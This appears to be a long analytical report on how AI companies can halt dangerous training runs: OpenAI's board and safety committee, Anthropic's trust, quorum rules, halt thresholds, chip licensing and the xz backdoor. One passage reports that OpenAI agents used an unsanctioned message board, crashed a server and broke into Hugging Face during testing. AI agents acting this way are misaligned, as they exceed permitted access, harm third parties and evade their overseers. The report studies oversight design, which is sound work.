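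The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company while many of them continued their research there. A board that orders a halt faces the same risk. If the staff disagree strongly enough and another company will hire them, the work may move instead of stopping.

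One reading of these events is that staff and investors defeated an important check. The board existed to put the nonprofit's mission above profit, and people with no vote on it reversed its most important decision within a week. The new board then had good reason to avoid another confrontation. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, during the exodus of safety staff that Daniel Kokotajlo described. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years.

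Some of the evidence for this reading is sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, argued that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission to enrich insiders. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman all suggested to the jury that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Altman agreed under cross-examination that he had heard people call him deceptive and a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, but this does not show that the accusation was true.

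On the other reading, the staff corrected a hasty and poorly explained decision. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of that review, the directors acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also didn't tell the company's hundreds of staff why they had dismissed him. The staff's ability to refuse a board's orders is also a protection, because a board might one day order something reckless.

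An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial left open whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. The court did not have to decide that, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's treatment of its charitable mission.

The evidence on motive favours the second reading, although the board that took over had commissioned the review. No public finding shows that the directors were trying to stop a particular model. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how staff would respond if the board justified a halt by citing a specific danger. Staff might well support such a halt, given how many AI employees signed the July 2026 letter calling for slower development. The episode is much stronger evidence that a board vote alone may not be enough. The directors had enough votes to remove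 Altman but lacked the support they needed to keep the company running without him.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

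The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is clearer than the one OpenAI's old board used in 2023, because the committee can stop a single release without dismissing anybody.

Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial on May 12, 2026, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The quotation appears in a September report by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), written by staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and of Encode AI.

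Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But the company accepted the two requests, so they do not show what would happen if it refused one. It is also unclear how long the delays were, which models they affected and what the committee had found.

The coalition doubts that the committee can supervise OpenAI closely enough. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive. When lawyers at the trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". The coalition concedes that the nonprofit doesn't need to do safety research itself, so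 Taylor's answer is only indirect evidence about its capacity for oversight. The committee may also have help that OpenAI has not disclosed.

What the committee learns matters as much as how many people it has. Some of OpenAI's agents began using an unsanctioned message board on the day Kolter testified, and the company later traced the following events:

- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
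- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server.
- On July 7, after fixing the server, the company resumed cyber evaluations.
- Later in July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. After the break-in, the company announced that the committee would oversee its investigation.

The power to halt a release would not have prevented this incident, because the models were still in testing. The committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions related to safety and security, and that right might cover a dangerous evaluation. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have stopped the tests.

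It is hard to establish who makes the final decision on a release. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or someone he designates decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), attributes the final decision to the committee. The accounts could both be right if Altman approves a release first and the committee can then overrule him. But the framework predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

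### Directors who sit on both sides

Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company it controls. For almost a year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only one who did not. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that it would name a second such director within a year. In July 2026, it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but put them on both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

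OpenAI met the requirement on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer and joined the Safety and Security Committee. His appointment makes one of the coalition's complaints out of date, but *OpenAI Report Card* points out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve on its board without also serving on the company's.

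Removing a director of the company would take six of the full board's 11 votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four more from people who might be voting on a colleague or on themselves. The committee can act without the full board, but its independence depends partly on who appoints its members.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, considers the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The directors must attend annual training on their separate duties to each organisation, but this does not reduce the overlap between the boards.

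Some directors have other ties to the business. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, the director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares. These ties give directors reasons to value OpenAI's growth apart from its mission and could make a pause expensive for them, though they do not show that anybody voted improperly.

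Christiano is among the directors least likely to approve releases out of habit. When he joined, he wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion. He had also been a founding trustee of Anthropic's trust. Two leading AI companies have thus relied on him as an independent check, which suggests that few people have both the expertise and the independence for the job.

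### How Anthropic's trustees could order a halt

Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not run the company. In the October filing, Anthropic states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees wanted to stop a training run, they would probably have to proceed as follows:

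1. They learn about the danger early enough to act.
2. They persuade the directors they have chosen to vote for a halt, or replace those who refuse.
3. Those directors win a vote of the whole board.
4. The chief executive carries out the decision, and engineers stop the run.

Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops thinks this is meant to give trustees time to act through their directors. The warning requirement may also explain why *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The actions known to require a warning do not include starting a training run.

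According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board currently consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule letting the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's trust therefore has more power than OpenAI's committee over who sits on the board, but less clearly stated power over releases.

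Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first five, which could have kept the trust faithful to the company's mission or made it less independent. Four trustees now serve: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

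None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Such trustees may be excellent at spotting a conflict of interest or a failing executive, but they would depend heavily on other people's explanations, many of them from the company, to judge a dispute over whether a model is safe to train.

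The ban on financial stakes also doesn't stop trustees from becoming dependent on the company in other ways. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust within months of joining it to become an executive at the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior posts at the company, some may hesitate to anger its managers.

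### Who can change Anthropic's trust?

A supermajority of stockholders could originally change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust called this power "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" (quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). They also explained that the company and groups of long-term stockholders could enforce the trust agreement.

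This kind of failsafe protects investors from trustees who behave irresponsibly. It can also protect them from trustees who do what Anthropic created the trust to do, such as choosing directors who would accept a large loss to stop a dangerous model. Which is more likely depends on how large the supermajority has to be and whose shares count. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about an earlier version of the charter, found that this version did set voting thresholds for changes to the trust.

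By October 2026, the charter no longer let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops therefore presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

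Anthropic rewrote its structure again for its stock market listing on November 19. The new structure gives a company owned by the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Other employees receive a different class of stock, with votes on only a few specified matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

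If he is right, the people who can override the trust are now mainly insiders. This protects the trustees from outside investors who want faster profits, but not from founders who disagree with them and have the staff's support. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees might be able to override the trustees by voting with the founders.

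### What happens as the founders leave

The founders' share ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. It therefore survives the first four departures, like the key in a 3-of-7 group. At the 10% annual departure rate used earlier, the share would have about a 49% chance of ending within ten years. At 5% a year, it would last about 22 years on average, twice as long as at 10%.

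The slower rate is more plausible so far. More than five years after starting Anthropic, all seven founders are initial members of the holding company. If each founder had a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance of all seven staying for five years would have been only about 3%. But the founders are friends and siblings who might leave over the same dispute, so the model could overestimate how long their control will last.

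The founders who remain decide by majority how to vote the share, so as founders leave, fewer people can hold control before it ends.

| Founders remaining | Founders who can direct 50.1% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

With only three founders left, two could decide almost every general stockholder vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes, so the public shareholders decide. The founders would keep their control even if they gave away their wealth, because the special share carries 50.1% of the vote however few ordinary shares they own.

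Once the founders' share lapses, the trust will be the main power over the company, because its share does not expire. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. That would slow any attempt to take over the elected seats, but it could also keep an unsuitable director in place longer. It is particularly important that the trust has enough members by then and that they are well informed. If the trust has relied on the founders to make the difficult decisions, it might have little practice in making them itself.

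Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone else would acquire the trust's share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the new owner did not support that purpose. But these provisions require directors to balance the public benefit against the interests of stockholders and other people the company affects, so directors acting in good faith could disagree about whether the same danger justifies a halt.

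### Weakening a rule without changing the board

OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general makes some amendments difficult. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the company's mission and any change to its charter that would harm the nonprofit's special shares. It must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission, a change of control or a reduction of its rights over the board, which gives them time to object. However, nine of the 11 people who would decide for the nonprofit also sit on the company board that would be asking for its approval.

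OpenAI's plan to go public could test these protections. If the structure makes a good valuation difficult, an expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the settlement. In September, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would continue after it goes public.

A company can also weaken its rules by adding a second set. The coalition calls OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*. It argues that the new document omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and that it mostly covers models for use outside the company. The difference matters legally because breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under Californian law.

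OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Its August 2026 pause on some Astra work supports this, since the company stopped before the newer framework required it to. But the *Preparedness Framework* is a voluntary commitment, so a director would have to rely on the newer framework to warn colleagues about fines.

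### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's old promise to pause training it could not control gave directors a rule to enforce. The company withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026, according to the anonymous essay *The Trust*. That was seven weeks before the trust's directors became a majority of the board. The new majority inherited a weaker rule than it would have had in January, though the timing does not show that anyone hurried the change to avoid those directors.

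According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators on its own but believes that other measures to slow development will work only if the whole industry adopts them. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. By this reasoning, a company that paused alone would give up its lead to developers who might be less careful, and the dangerous technology would arrive anyway.

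That argument is persuasive for a long pause meant to delay a whole generation of technology, but weaker for a pause to deal with a fault in one company's own systems. A model that has escaped its test environment is dangerous whatever competitors are doing, and stopping it may take days or weeks instead of years. OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026 for problems of this kind.

*The Trust* also notes that the old commitment's fixed limit gave the company an incentive to misreport how close its models were to it. People who know that a bad test result will stop their work may find reasons to choose an easier test. Removing the limit reduces that temptation, but so would letting outside evaluators run the tests.

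The change makes it harder for a director to begin making the case for halting a run. Under the old rule, the director could point to a promise and ask colleagues to explain why it did not apply. Now the director has to persuade a majority that stopping is worth the cost. That cost could include lost investment as well as lost sales, because Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

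## Should a missing quorum mean stop or continue?

A director who wants to halt a training run has to win a vote, and if no vote takes place, the run continues. Every shared decision has a default like this for when the custodians do not act. As custodians leave, more decisions are settled by default, so the choice of default also determines who gains from their departure.

### Who gains from an empty seat

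Suppose a company has seven custodians, and every decision needs four of them. Under one rule, a training run continues unless four custodians vote to halt it. If three seats are empty, the remaining four must vote unanimously to halt the run, and if four are empty, the remaining three cannot halt it at all. A chief executive who wants the run to finish therefore gains from every vacancy, and can prevent a halt by recruiting replacements slowly, without persuading or threatening anyone.

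Under the opposite rule, the run stops at the end of each month unless four custodians renew its permission. Vacancies make renewal harder, so the chief executive has a reason to fill them quickly, though perhaps with friends. But anyone who can prevent a quorum has a veto. Blocking a renewal takes four custodians when all seven seats are filled and two when five are filled. When only four are filled, a single custodian can stop the run by not showing up. A competitor could also stop it by hiring enough custodians away.

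A company could avoid both problems by letting the remaining custodians act for the whole group, but then anyone who can remove custodians can choose who remains. In 2025, President Trump removed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates member-owned lenders. The agency then announced that its one remaining member was a quorum (Bednar and Phillips, *Commission Quorums*, 2026).

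### Public boards without a quorum

US federal boards provide the best evidence on defaults, because the law sets many of their quorums and their vacancies are public. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats. In 1947, Congress raised the board's quorum from two members to three and let the board delegate its powers to groups of at least three members.

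In late 2007, the National Labor Relations Board expected to lose its quorum and delegated its powers to a group of three members. One soon left, and the other two carried on, reasoning that two members were a quorum of the group. They decided nearly 600 cases in 27 months, according to Jones Day's *New Process Steel, L.P. v. NLRB* (2010). In June 2010, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was illegal, because the group had to keep at least three members. The majority acknowledged the board's "understandable desire to keep its doors open despite vacancies", as The Indiana Lawyer's *SCOTUS rules on Indiana steel plant case* reports.

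The ruling came too late to prevent any of those decisions, but a later board could reconsider them. An AI company could not reverse an invalid approval as easily if the training run had finished and someone had copied the model.

The Court also suggested that powers the board had already given its staff could survive the loss of a quorum. In 2011, the board gave its general counsel authority over most of its court cases whenever it lacked a quorum, according to an NLRB notice. This helped in January 2025, when Trump removed one of the board's three remaining members. The board could no longer decide cases, but its regional offices continued to investigate complaints and hold union elections.

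Bednar and Phillips list 15 federal commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and October 7, 2025. Eight lost their quorum when the president removed a member, three when a member resigned and three when a member's term expired. The remaining commission had never had enough members to begin work.

The next table covers three of the 15. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on campaign money, and the Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs.

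| Board | What it could not do | What continued | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLRB | Decide cases or issue rules | Investigations, union elections and court cases | Regained its quorum on January 7, 2026 |
| FEC | Hold hearings, issue rules or penalise violations | Publishing finance reports and flagging errors | Two of six members on December 7, 2026; needs four |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Decide appeals | Initial decisions by its judges | No quorum on October 7, 2025 |

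The NLRB's new quorum was fragile. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *The Board Is Back* (2025) that it would last only through August 2026, when one of the three members' terms would end. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (September 2026) suggests that the board still had a quorum but would lose it if one member were removed.

The FEC went without a quorum for 19 months, its longest period without one. On December 7, 2026, the Senate was due to vote on two nominees who would restore it, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the Senate to confirm them. By then, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting. About a third were close to a five-year limit, after which the commission can no longer seek civil penalties, even with a quorum restored.

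At the Merit Systems Protection Board, a dismissal usually stands until somebody overturns it. The board lost its quorum in early 2025, when one of its three members retired and Trump removed another, just as his administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees. The government, as the employer, therefore gained from the empty seats, whatever the reason for the removal. A board can also go years without a quorum without anyone planning it. This one had none from 2017 to 2022, when the Senate was slow to confirm nominees from both Trump and Biden, and 3,800 cases piled up.

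Removals have since become easier. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Ten days later, the administration removed three of the four members of the Election Assistance Commission or let them resign. The commission can no longer update its guidelines for voting machines, Legis1 reports.

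Bednar and Phillips write that a president might remove commissioners either to replace opponents with allies or to disable a commission whose work the president dislikes. They argue that the Constitution may forbid removals that destroy a quorum, because the president has a duty to see that the laws are carried out. They made this argument before the June ruling, which strengthened the president's side of the dispute.

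When these boards lost their quorums, they could no longer act, but the activities they supervised continued. Campaigns kept spending money while the FEC was unable to penalise them. An AI company's safety committee would be in the same position if its only power were to vote for a halt. A rule that the committee "may not act without a quorum" would let the training run continue, even though it sounds cautious. To make stopping the default, the company has to write a rule about the run itself, such as one requiring engineers to pause it within a week if the committee falls below four members.

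### How many votes should a halt need?

If the system continues by default, the number of votes needed to halt it matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven custodians has a 30% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, because they are asleep, unconvinced or afraid, and a 2% chance of wrongly voting to halt in a false alarm.

If a halt needs four votes, it fails when three or fewer custodians act. The binomial formula used earlier for departures gives the chance of each case:

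- nobody acts: 0.3^7 = 0.0002
- one acts: 7 × 0.7 × 0.3^6 = 0.0036
- two act: 21 × 0.7² × 0.3^5 = 0.0250
- three act: 35 × 0.7³ × 0.3^4 = 0.0972

These add up to 0.126, so the halt fails in about 13% of emergencies. If two votes are enough, the halt fails only when at most one person acts, which happens in about 0.4% of emergencies.

In a false alarm, the chance that no custodian wrongly votes to halt is 0.98^7, or 0.868. If any one custodian can halt the run, about 13% of false alarms will therefore stop it. The chance that exactly one custodian votes wrongly is 7 × 0.02 × 0.98^6, or 0.124, so requiring two votes reduces false halts to about 0.8% of false alarms.

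| Votes needed to halt | Missed emergencies | Missed emergencies with three seats empty | False halts per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3% | 35% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 13% | 76% | 0.0005% |

A low threshold also works better after custodians leave. With three seats empty, a rule requiring four votes misses about three emergencies in four, while a rule requiring two misses about one in twelve.

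The best threshold for halting depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose there are 50 for every real emergency. Lowering the threshold from four votes to two then causes about three extra false halts for each additional emergency it catches. Lowering it from two votes to one causes about 1,700 for each, because two votes already catch nearly every emergency. A one-vote threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing an emergency would be more than about 1,700 times as bad as a false halt. That could be true when a model is about to escape, but not for most faults in a training run.

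These figures assume that custodians fail independently. But they may rely on the same alert system, get the same briefing from the team that wants to continue, or fear the same chief executive. Suppose that a shared cause makes all seven fail in 10% of emergencies, and that each custodian's overall chance of failing is still 30%. Most of the benefit of the lower threshold then disappears, because the two-vote rule misses about 10% of emergencies instead of 0.4%, while the four-vote rule misses 14% instead of 13%.

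Fear is especially hard to overcome this way. In the earlier example, once the boldest of the five worried custodians had retired, even a threshold of one vote would not have produced a halt, because nobody would vote first. False alarms can also have a common cause, such as a faulty monitor that shows all seven custodians the same alarming result, and they might then unanimously halt a harmless run.

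### Few to stop, many to restart

A company could let two custodians halt a run but require four to restart it. US missile crews follow a similar principle, since one launch centre can inhibit a launch but it takes two to carry one out.

The argument depends mainly on which mistakes people can undo. If two custodians halt a run by mistake, the company loses time until the others reverse the decision. If too few custodians act to halt a dangerous run, the run continues, and the model might copy itself or help someone carry out an attack before they can try again. A halt may also have to happen within minutes, while a restart can usually wait until everyone has examined the evidence. The person who notices a danger may be alone, whereas the people who want to restart usually include senior managers who can bring the custodians together.

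*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) presents software that applies this principle to AI agents. When an agent drifts too far from its approved behaviour and does not recover, the software halts it and assembles a record of what happened. The agent cannot restart itself. A person on a fixed list must decide whether to resume the agent, refuse to resume it, or change its limits, and then sign both the decision and the record. The company can require several signatures. In a test with a two-signature rule, all 2,000 attempts to use one stolen key to restart an agent failed.

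Changing the list of signers also needs a signed approval, and the software rejects anything a signer signs after the company removes them. But the proof that every halt gets resolved does not cover cases where the signing devices are unreachable. The agent would then stay halted, which is safe if stopping it is harmless but not if people depend on it.

The most obvious objection to making halts easy and restarts hard is cost. A large training run occupies expensive chips even while halted, so a company with a low halting threshold will sometimes pay for them to sit idle needlessly. Companies that suffer many false halts may also start to ignore alarms or quietly raise the threshold.

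A small group could also use its power to halt runs as a way to bargain. Two custodians could halt every run until the company gave them more money or dropped a project they disliked for reasons unrelated to safety. The other five could restart the run, but the two could halt it again the next day. A company could forbid a second halt based on the same evidence, but somebody would have to decide whether the evidence was really new. A similar tactic was rumoured at the Federal Communications Commission during Trump's first term. According to Bednar and Phillips, there were rumours that its only Democrat would resign to deprive it of a quorum and delay its repeal of internet rules.

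Departures can also make a high restart threshold impossible to meet. If four of seven seats were empty, the three remaining custodians could not restart a run. Letting a majority of the remaining custodians decide would solve that problem, but an executive who disliked a halt could then dismiss the custodians who called it and restart the run with the votes of the rest.

Halting a service that people already use raises a different problem from halting a training run. If a hospital relies on a model to help read scans, shutting the model down may delay treatment. The company could keep an older model ready as a replacement, or switch off only the dangerous functions. It could also set a higher threshold for halting a public service than for halting an experiment. Each of these measures works only if the company prepares it before the halt.

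### Permissions that expire unless renewed

If a permission has an end date, the activity it allows stops unless custodians extend the permission. A frightened or absent custodian then makes it more likely that the activity stops.

The signed training licences proposed for AI chips would work this way, since a chip would stop when its allowance ran out unless a new licence arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design that spreads thousands of these licence checks across each chip. Each check controls an essential part of the chip, so disabling one would not help an owner evade the rule.

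In a milder version, an expired licence slows the chip to 1% of its normal performance. A training run with ten days left would then take almost three years to finish. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of licensing in a proposed worldwide "pause button" for large training runs.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence, but Ansari concludes that off-switches that can resist a determined owner need more research. Chips that require several parties to sign a training run are further away, and nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

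Governments would probably care more than anyone else whether a missing quorum means stop or continue. Suppose five countries control the licences for the chips in a sixth. If all five must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut down the sixth country's AI industry by doing nothing. If three approvals are enough, a shutdown takes three refusals. If the chips instead keep working until all five agree to disable them, one friendly government can keep them running. Ansari considers political objections the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give others such leverage over them. Some proposals would spread the power among several countries, but nobody has worked out the details.

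Expiring permissions also have to be renewed regularly, which becomes harder as custodians leave. Suppose a run needs four of seven custodians to renew it every month, and each has a 10% chance of missing any given renewal. The chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is about 3%, but it rises to 64% if two seats are empty. Weekly renewals would stop a dangerous run sooner, but with two seats empty they would make an accidental stop almost certain.

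A grace period helps. If the custodians can try again a few days later, and their absences on the two dates are unrelated, the yearly risk with monthly renewals and two empty seats falls from 64% to about 8%. But a run nobody has approved can continue for those extra days.

When renewal is difficult and stopping would cause serious disruption, people look for a way around the rule. ICANN did so openly in 2020, when staff used absent officers' keys to keep the internet's root key working. Public bodies have done it by changing their definition of a quorum. The Federal Trade Commission once required three of its five members for a quorum. In 2005, after its chair repeatedly had to withdraw from cases, it changed the rule to a majority of the members in office who could take part. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission normally needs three members, but if fewer are in office, its rules let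 all of them form a quorum. In 2025, four of its five members left, which in theory let the last one act alone.

Bednar and Phillips examined 76 commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rule in the laws that created them. Many commissions had written their own rules, which helped them keep working despite vacancies. An AI company has the same incentive to keep working. If its managers can redefine the quorum during a shortage of custodians, they will probably get around a rule that requires stopping once stopping becomes expensive.

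Congress took a more careful approach with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had repeatedly lost its quorum. Three members are normally a quorum, but if vacancies leave only two, those two can act for six months from the latest vacancy. An AI company could use a shorter version. It might let two remaining custodians extend an existing permission once, for two weeks, but not approve a new run or change the rule. That would give the company time to find replacements but not let it continue indefinitely without them.

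## What keeps shared control working for years?

A short extension gives a company time to find new custodians, but the company also needs rules about who chooses them, how long they serve and how to check that they would act. AI companies have published few such rules. Most of the evidence for individual measures comes from other fields, and nobody has tested all the measures together.

### Appointing and replacing custodians

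The executive whom custodians check should not appoint them. A chief executive who fills each vacancy with a friend can take over the group without breaking any rule. Suppose a company has seven halt custodians, and two votes are needed to halt a run and four to restart it. An outside trust could appoint three custodians, a public body could appoint two, and the staff could elect two. Custodians from any one source could then halt a run, but they would need votes from another source to restart it. Dividing appointments this way slows them and brings in people who know less about the company. The appointers may also come to depend on the company.

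Staggered terms stop a whole group from changing at once. If seven custodians serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, an appointer who wants to replace four of them normally has to wait three to four years. Without such a schedule, start dates can bunch, as they did at the root key's eastern site. All seven officers there began between 2022 and 2025, and they may also leave at about the same time.

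At a 10% yearly departure rate, only about half of custodians would finish a seven-year term. A successor should therefore serve only the rest of the predecessor's term, or the end dates will drift and several may fall in the same year. Terms should not be renewable, because a custodian who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The drawback is that the group regularly loses its most experienced member.

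Trained reserves let a group fill a seat within days. With seven seats and the same 10% rate, the chance of more than one departure in a year is about 16%, and the chance of more than two is about 3%. Two reserves, topped up every year, would usually be enough. At OpenAI's staff turnover of about 20%, two would be too few in about one year in six. Reserves need vetting, pay and practice even if they never serve, and some will leave before the group needs them.

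Where possible, a group should replace one person at a time, which is the usual advice for key ceremonies. This also stops an appointer from changing several votes at once. But if several people leave together, some seats stay empty for longer.

A deadline for filling seats limits how much an executive can gain by delaying. If a group of seven loses 10% of its members a year and takes 14 months to replace each one, as Anthropic's trust once did, it has about 0.7 empty seats on average. With a 60-day deadline, the average falls to about 0.1. Missing the deadline needs a consequence, such as automatically seating the first reserve on day 61. But a deadline can push appointers to accept a weak candidate, or one an attacker has prepared.

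Limits on removal protect custodians who cast unpopular votes. A company could allow removal only for listed reasons, such as misconduct or repeated absence, and only after a reviewer it does not control has examined the evidence. These limits will sometimes keep an unsuitable custodian in place longer. The company could still dismiss a custodian who is also an employee from their regular job, so losing that job should not automatically end their term as custodian.

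Someone could also remove a custodian by falsely reporting a failure. Benaloh and colleagues considered this risk when they proposed replacing human election custodians with secure hardware. An administrator might report that a device had failed so that the device never had to prove it had erased its share. They therefore require the remaining devices to refresh their shares after every exclusion, and they warn that the administrator must add new devices before too few remain. The same rule would suit human custodians, because a refresh protects the group whether or not the stated reason for a removal is true.

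Custodians also need money and staff that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes a decision. They need engineers to read the logs, lawyers to defend a halt and someone to organise drills. The company could put several years of funding into an account that the outside appointer controls. This is expensive, and well-paid custodians may be reluctant to risk their posts, but unpaid and overworked ones are easier to wear down.

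### How an attacker became a custodian of xz

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as an unpaid hobby, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending the project small, useful changes. Tan then gained control in stages:

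- From spring 2022, two other accounts pressed Collin for months to appoint another maintainer. *Closing the Chain* (2025) describes them as suspected fakes.
- By December 2022, Tan could add changes to the project directly.
- In July 2023, Tan turned off a feature in the automated tests that an outside service ran on the code. This made the later attack harder to notice, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).
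- In January 2024, the project's website moved to a service under Tan's control.
- In February 2024, Tan released a version with a backdoor hidden in test files. It watched for secret commands at the start of remote logins, as *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) explains.

The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. The project had therefore gone from a 1-of-1 rule to a 1-of-2 rule. Having a second maintainer let the project continue if Collin stopped work, but it also doubled the number of people who could ruin it.

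The developer Andres Freund, who did not consider himself a security researcher, found the backdoor about five weeks after the release. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) recounts that he was investigating why remote logins used so much processor time and at first suspected an ordinary slowdown. By the time he found the backdoor, the Linux distribution Fedora had included the altered program in a release.

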